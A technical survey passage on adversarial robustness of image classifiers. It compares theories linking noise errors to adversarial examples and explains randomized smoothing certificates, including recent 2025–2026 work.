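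Most results for ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images were close to this prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Each point in the comparison is a median over 50 images, so individual images could be exceptions. The attack was also limited to a distance of 1.

A photograph of a panda shows how an exception can arise. At a noise level of 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were flat too, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies as indris. A prediction based on one wrong class doesn't cover the others, so a test has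 to count every kind of error.

By the isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ for any classifier whose error rate in noise, $\mu$, is below one half. A flat boundary reaches this limit. Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image and found that all five of their networks were already close to the limit, so the only way to make the noisy copies much more robust is to reduce the error rate in noise. The theorem does not cover the clean image to which the noise was added.

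Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two signs of the same problem, and that a strangely shaped decision boundary is not needed to explain why attacks succeed so close to an image. Errors on noisy images are hard to remove, though. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

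They also recommend using noise to check proposed defences, since the test takes little computation. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to the attacker, and none of those tested improved accuracy in noise. However, the check can also reject a defence that works. An adversarially trained MNIST network was robust to small L-infinity changes, apparently because it had learned to round each pixel to black or white. Under noise of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

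Robustness to noise does not carry over to every other disturbance either. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy on noisy images but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% on images with severely altered contrast.

### Curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, work out how flat the decision boundary has to be for perturbations that are partly random and partly adversarial. They pick a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the predicted class. When $k = n$, this is an ordinary adversarial attack, and when $k = 1$, it is a step along one random line.

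If an attacker can perturb a linear classifier's input only within a random $k$-dimensional subspace of the $n$ input dimensions, the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as the shortest one overall. When $k$ is 1% of $n$, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long, which may still be invisible.

Fawzi and colleagues measure a boundary's curvature by the largest ball that fits against it on either side without crossing it. A small ball means a sharp bend. If the ball's radius is large enough at every point, the factor $\sqrt{n/k}$ still holds approximately for a curved boundary. For the photograph, with 1,000 classes and a random 1% of the dimensions, their formulas give a factor between 8 and 16 with probability 96% if the radius is at least about 600 times the distance to the boundary.

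The condition becomes much stricter as the subspace shrinks. For a single random direction and two classes, the radius must be about 800 million times the distance for the guarantee to hold even 80% of the time. The theorem is therefore much more informative about partly random perturbations than about pure noise.

In experiments on LeNet and two ImageNet classifiers, the measured factor averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the $\sqrt{n/k}$ prediction, even with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. This suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat. They also look nearly flat in two-dimensional slices through the input space, although a slice cannot rule out sharp bends in other directions.

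### When large noise finds nothing

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, also begins with a flat boundary but reaches a much more pessimistic view of testing with noise. If a perturbation is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image, its chance of crossing a boundary at distance $d$ is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2},$$

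which falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Their main model has two classes of data, each spread over a ball of radius 1. The balls' centres are close together, but in high dimensions the balls share almost none of their volume. A flat boundary runs midway between the centres. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly all the data lie at about the same small distance from the boundary. Their theorems give the following results when each centre is 0.05 from the boundary, the data are spread evenly and there are 150,528 dimensions.

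- The classifier mislabels fewer than one input in $10^{82}$.
- A perturbation of length 0.06 can change the answer on at least 99.97% of inputs.
- A random perturbation from a ball of radius 2.5, which is 50 times the distance from a centre to the boundary, changes the answer at most 2 times in 10 million.

In this model, the gradient is the best direction for an attack, and a perturbation that pushes one input well past the boundary does the same to most others in its class. Sutton and colleagues extend the results to moderately curved boundaries.

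The first model's result depends on the gap between the data and the boundary. In a second model, which has no gap, each class fills half a ball and the two flat faces touch. Most of the data again lie close to the boundary, but as the dimension grows, their distance from it now shrinks at the same rate as the noise's component towards it. In high dimensions, noise of length 0.5 changes the answer in about 15% of draws, so random testing easily exposes the weakness.

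Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. For each image on which a gradient attack could change the network's answer, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the successful attack. The last three columns give the share of these images on which at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer. For the first three datasets, the networks separated two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

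| Test images | Attack succeeds | Noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1.4% |

### Two lessons for testing

The two accounts use the same geometry, but Ford and colleagues fix the noise per coordinate, so the noise vector gets longer as dimensions are added. Sutton and colleagues instead fix the vector's length $r$, so the noise per coordinate shrinks to about $r/\sqrt{n}$. A boundary at distance $d$ is then $z = d\sqrt{n}/r$ standard deviations away. Sutton and colleagues' bound is approximately $\tfrac12 e^{-z^2/2}$, which falls at the same exponential rate as the normal tail in Ford and colleagues' formula.

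This explains why random noise ten times as long as the attack caused so few errors on ImageNet. If the decision boundary were flat, the noise would have to be 167 times as long as the attack to cause a 1% error rate on an ImageNet image, and 24 times as long on a CIFAR-10 image.

In 2,000 draws, random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation exposed an error on 41% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the boundaries were flat and lay exactly where the attack crossed them, the noise would have exposed an error on fewer than one image in 30,000. The attack probably overestimated many of the distances to the boundary, because it tried only one direction per image. In one traffic-sign task, noise no longer than the attack's perturbation changed the answer on 2.5% of the attackable training images, which would be impossible if the attack had found the shortest perturbation.

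Two of Sutton and colleagues' own examples show the same pattern. Noise of length 19.4 changed the network's answer for an image of a cat in 83 of 2,000 draws, and noise of length 3.9 changed it for an aeroplane in 4 of 2,000. From these rates, Ford and colleagues' formula estimates that the nearest error is 0.61 away for the cat and 0.20 away for the aeroplane. The attack needed perturbations of length 1.94 and 0.39. Either the attack missed closer errors, or the decision boundaries curve towards the images.

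Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples and that finding none can give false reassurance. Ford and colleagues conclude that errors under noise are a useful warning. Both conclusions are right, but they apply to different tests. A tester who adds noise a few times larger than the attack they are worried about and sees no errors has learned almost nothing. A tester who raises the noise until errors appear can convert the error rate into a distance to the boundary. This estimate is reasonable if the boundary is nearly flat, but it can miss a thin spike in the boundary.

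Their results conflict more directly on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attack. In Sutton and colleagues' nine main CIFAR-10 tasks, training with the strongest noise left the average share of test images that could be attacked at 90%, while average accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. The average length of a successful attack rose only from 0.91 to 1.01. With the weakest noise, it fell to 0.51.

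Part of the difference may come from how each group added the noise. Ford and colleagues varied its strength from zero upwards, so their networks also saw nearly clean images. Sutton and colleagues trained theirs on images with noise vectors of almost constant length, then tested them on clean ones. The change from noisy to clean images could explain much of the lost accuracy, but it is less clear why weak noise would make attacks easier.

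### Why counting votes gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise to turn a classifier into a new one with a robustness guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier outputs most often when normal noise is added to the input. Earlier work had proposed the technique with weaker guarantees.

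Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier votes "cat" on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts the centre of the noise, so some inputs become more likely and others less. We want to know how many votes "cat" can lose as a result.

Nobody knows where the base classifier votes against "cat", so the proof assumes the most harmful arrangement. The shift raises the probability of an input more the further it lies in the direction of $\delta$. The opposing votes therefore do the most damage if they fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For their share to be $1-p$ before the shift, this boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. The shift moves the centre closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2$, which leaves "cat" with a share of

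$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half, and the smoothed answer stays the same, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For any number of classes, the certified radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ is the top class's share of the votes and $p_B$ is the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

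The two-class radius is the earlier distance formula with $1-p$ as the error rate. The formula gives a guaranteed radius for the smoothed classifier, because a thin spike of errors contains too few of the noisy samples to change the majority vote. It is only an estimate for the base classifier, and such a spike could make it badly wrong, so an adversarial example may still lie right beside the image.

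Smoothing also avoids the difficulty of bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. Later work showed that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a class's vote share gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base network.

### From samples to a certificate

No one can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to count its votes. They then use the binomial distribution to calculate a lower limit on that class's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. If the limit is one half or less, the algorithm gives no certificate.

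With a noise level of 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 votes for one class, the lower limit on that class's probability is 98.9% and the certified radius is 0.57. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.95, or 3.8 times the noise level, because 100,000 draws cannot rule out a few dissenting votes in a larger sample.

This method does not assume that confidence scores are normally distributed, although Levy and Katz cite it as one that does. The theorem holds for any base classifier, even one that answers at random, and the algorithm counts votes for each class without using confidence scores. The method requires only the input noise to be normally distributed, and the tester generates that noise, so there is no need to check for normality with Anderson-Darling or correct for non-normality with Box-Cox.

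The table gives results for ImageNet, where the base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

| Noise level | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1, 19% at a radius of 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. Each certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noise samples, but the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images.

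Smoothing only has to show that random perturbations rarely change the base classifier's answer. The number of samples this takes depends on the radius divided by the noise level, not on the number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need exponentially many samples because so few random perturbations change the answer, but their objection applies to finding a harmful perturbation, which smoothing doesn't have to do. The main limitation is that the base classifier must still recognise images under noise strong enough to give a useful radius.

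### Randomized smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing remains a standard method for large image classifiers. Hu and colleagues write that researchers have studied it extensively on ImageNet and improved it with diffusion models, which remove much of the noise before the image reaches the base classifier. They see two basic limitations: the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%, and each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs, while a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit needs one.

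The first limitation, the chance of a false certificate, is fairly minor. When the votes are unanimous, tripling the number of draws reduces that chance from one in 1,000 to one in a billion for the same radius. The heavy computation is harder to avoid, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce it. Cohen and colleagues used the same noise level for every input, a restriction that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) seeks to remove.

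The method is still attractive mainly because it works with any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this property to write the certificate as a function of the vote share alone. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language-model system that detects attacks on computer networks. The system's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper attributes to a cautious binomial bound based on only 200 samples. But the attacks were designed against a different model, which usually makes them weaker, and the measured figure excluded inputs that the system misclassified even before an attack. Both would widen the gap even if the bound were exact.
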